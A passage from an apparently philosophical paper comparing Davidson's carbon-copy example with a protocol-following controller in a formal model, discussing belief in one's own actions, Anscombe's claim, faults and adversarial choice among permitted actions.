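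The man and the controller also differ in what they believe. Davidson's writer need not believe that he is making ten copies. In the model, an agent that acts by following its protocol always records the action, and therefore always believes that it acted:

occ<sub>i</sub>(*o*) → *B*<sub>i</sub> occ<sub>i</sub>(*o*).

This is a weak version of Anscombe's claim, with belief in place of knowledge, and it follows from the rules for keeping records. It also fits her remark about unawareness. If a fault makes the controller close the valve without recording it, the controller does not believe that it closed the valve, and the closing does not count as a correct occurrence in the model. But the model cannot show whether any of these actions was intentional, because it represents only whether an action came from the protocol or a fault. When the protocol permits several actions, the adversary chooses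 among them, so the agent has no reason of its own for the one it takes.

Davidson's writer can settle his doubt by lifting the top sheets and looking at the tenth copy, but the controller can't settle its doubt by inspecting the valve, because the inspection only gives it another log entry.
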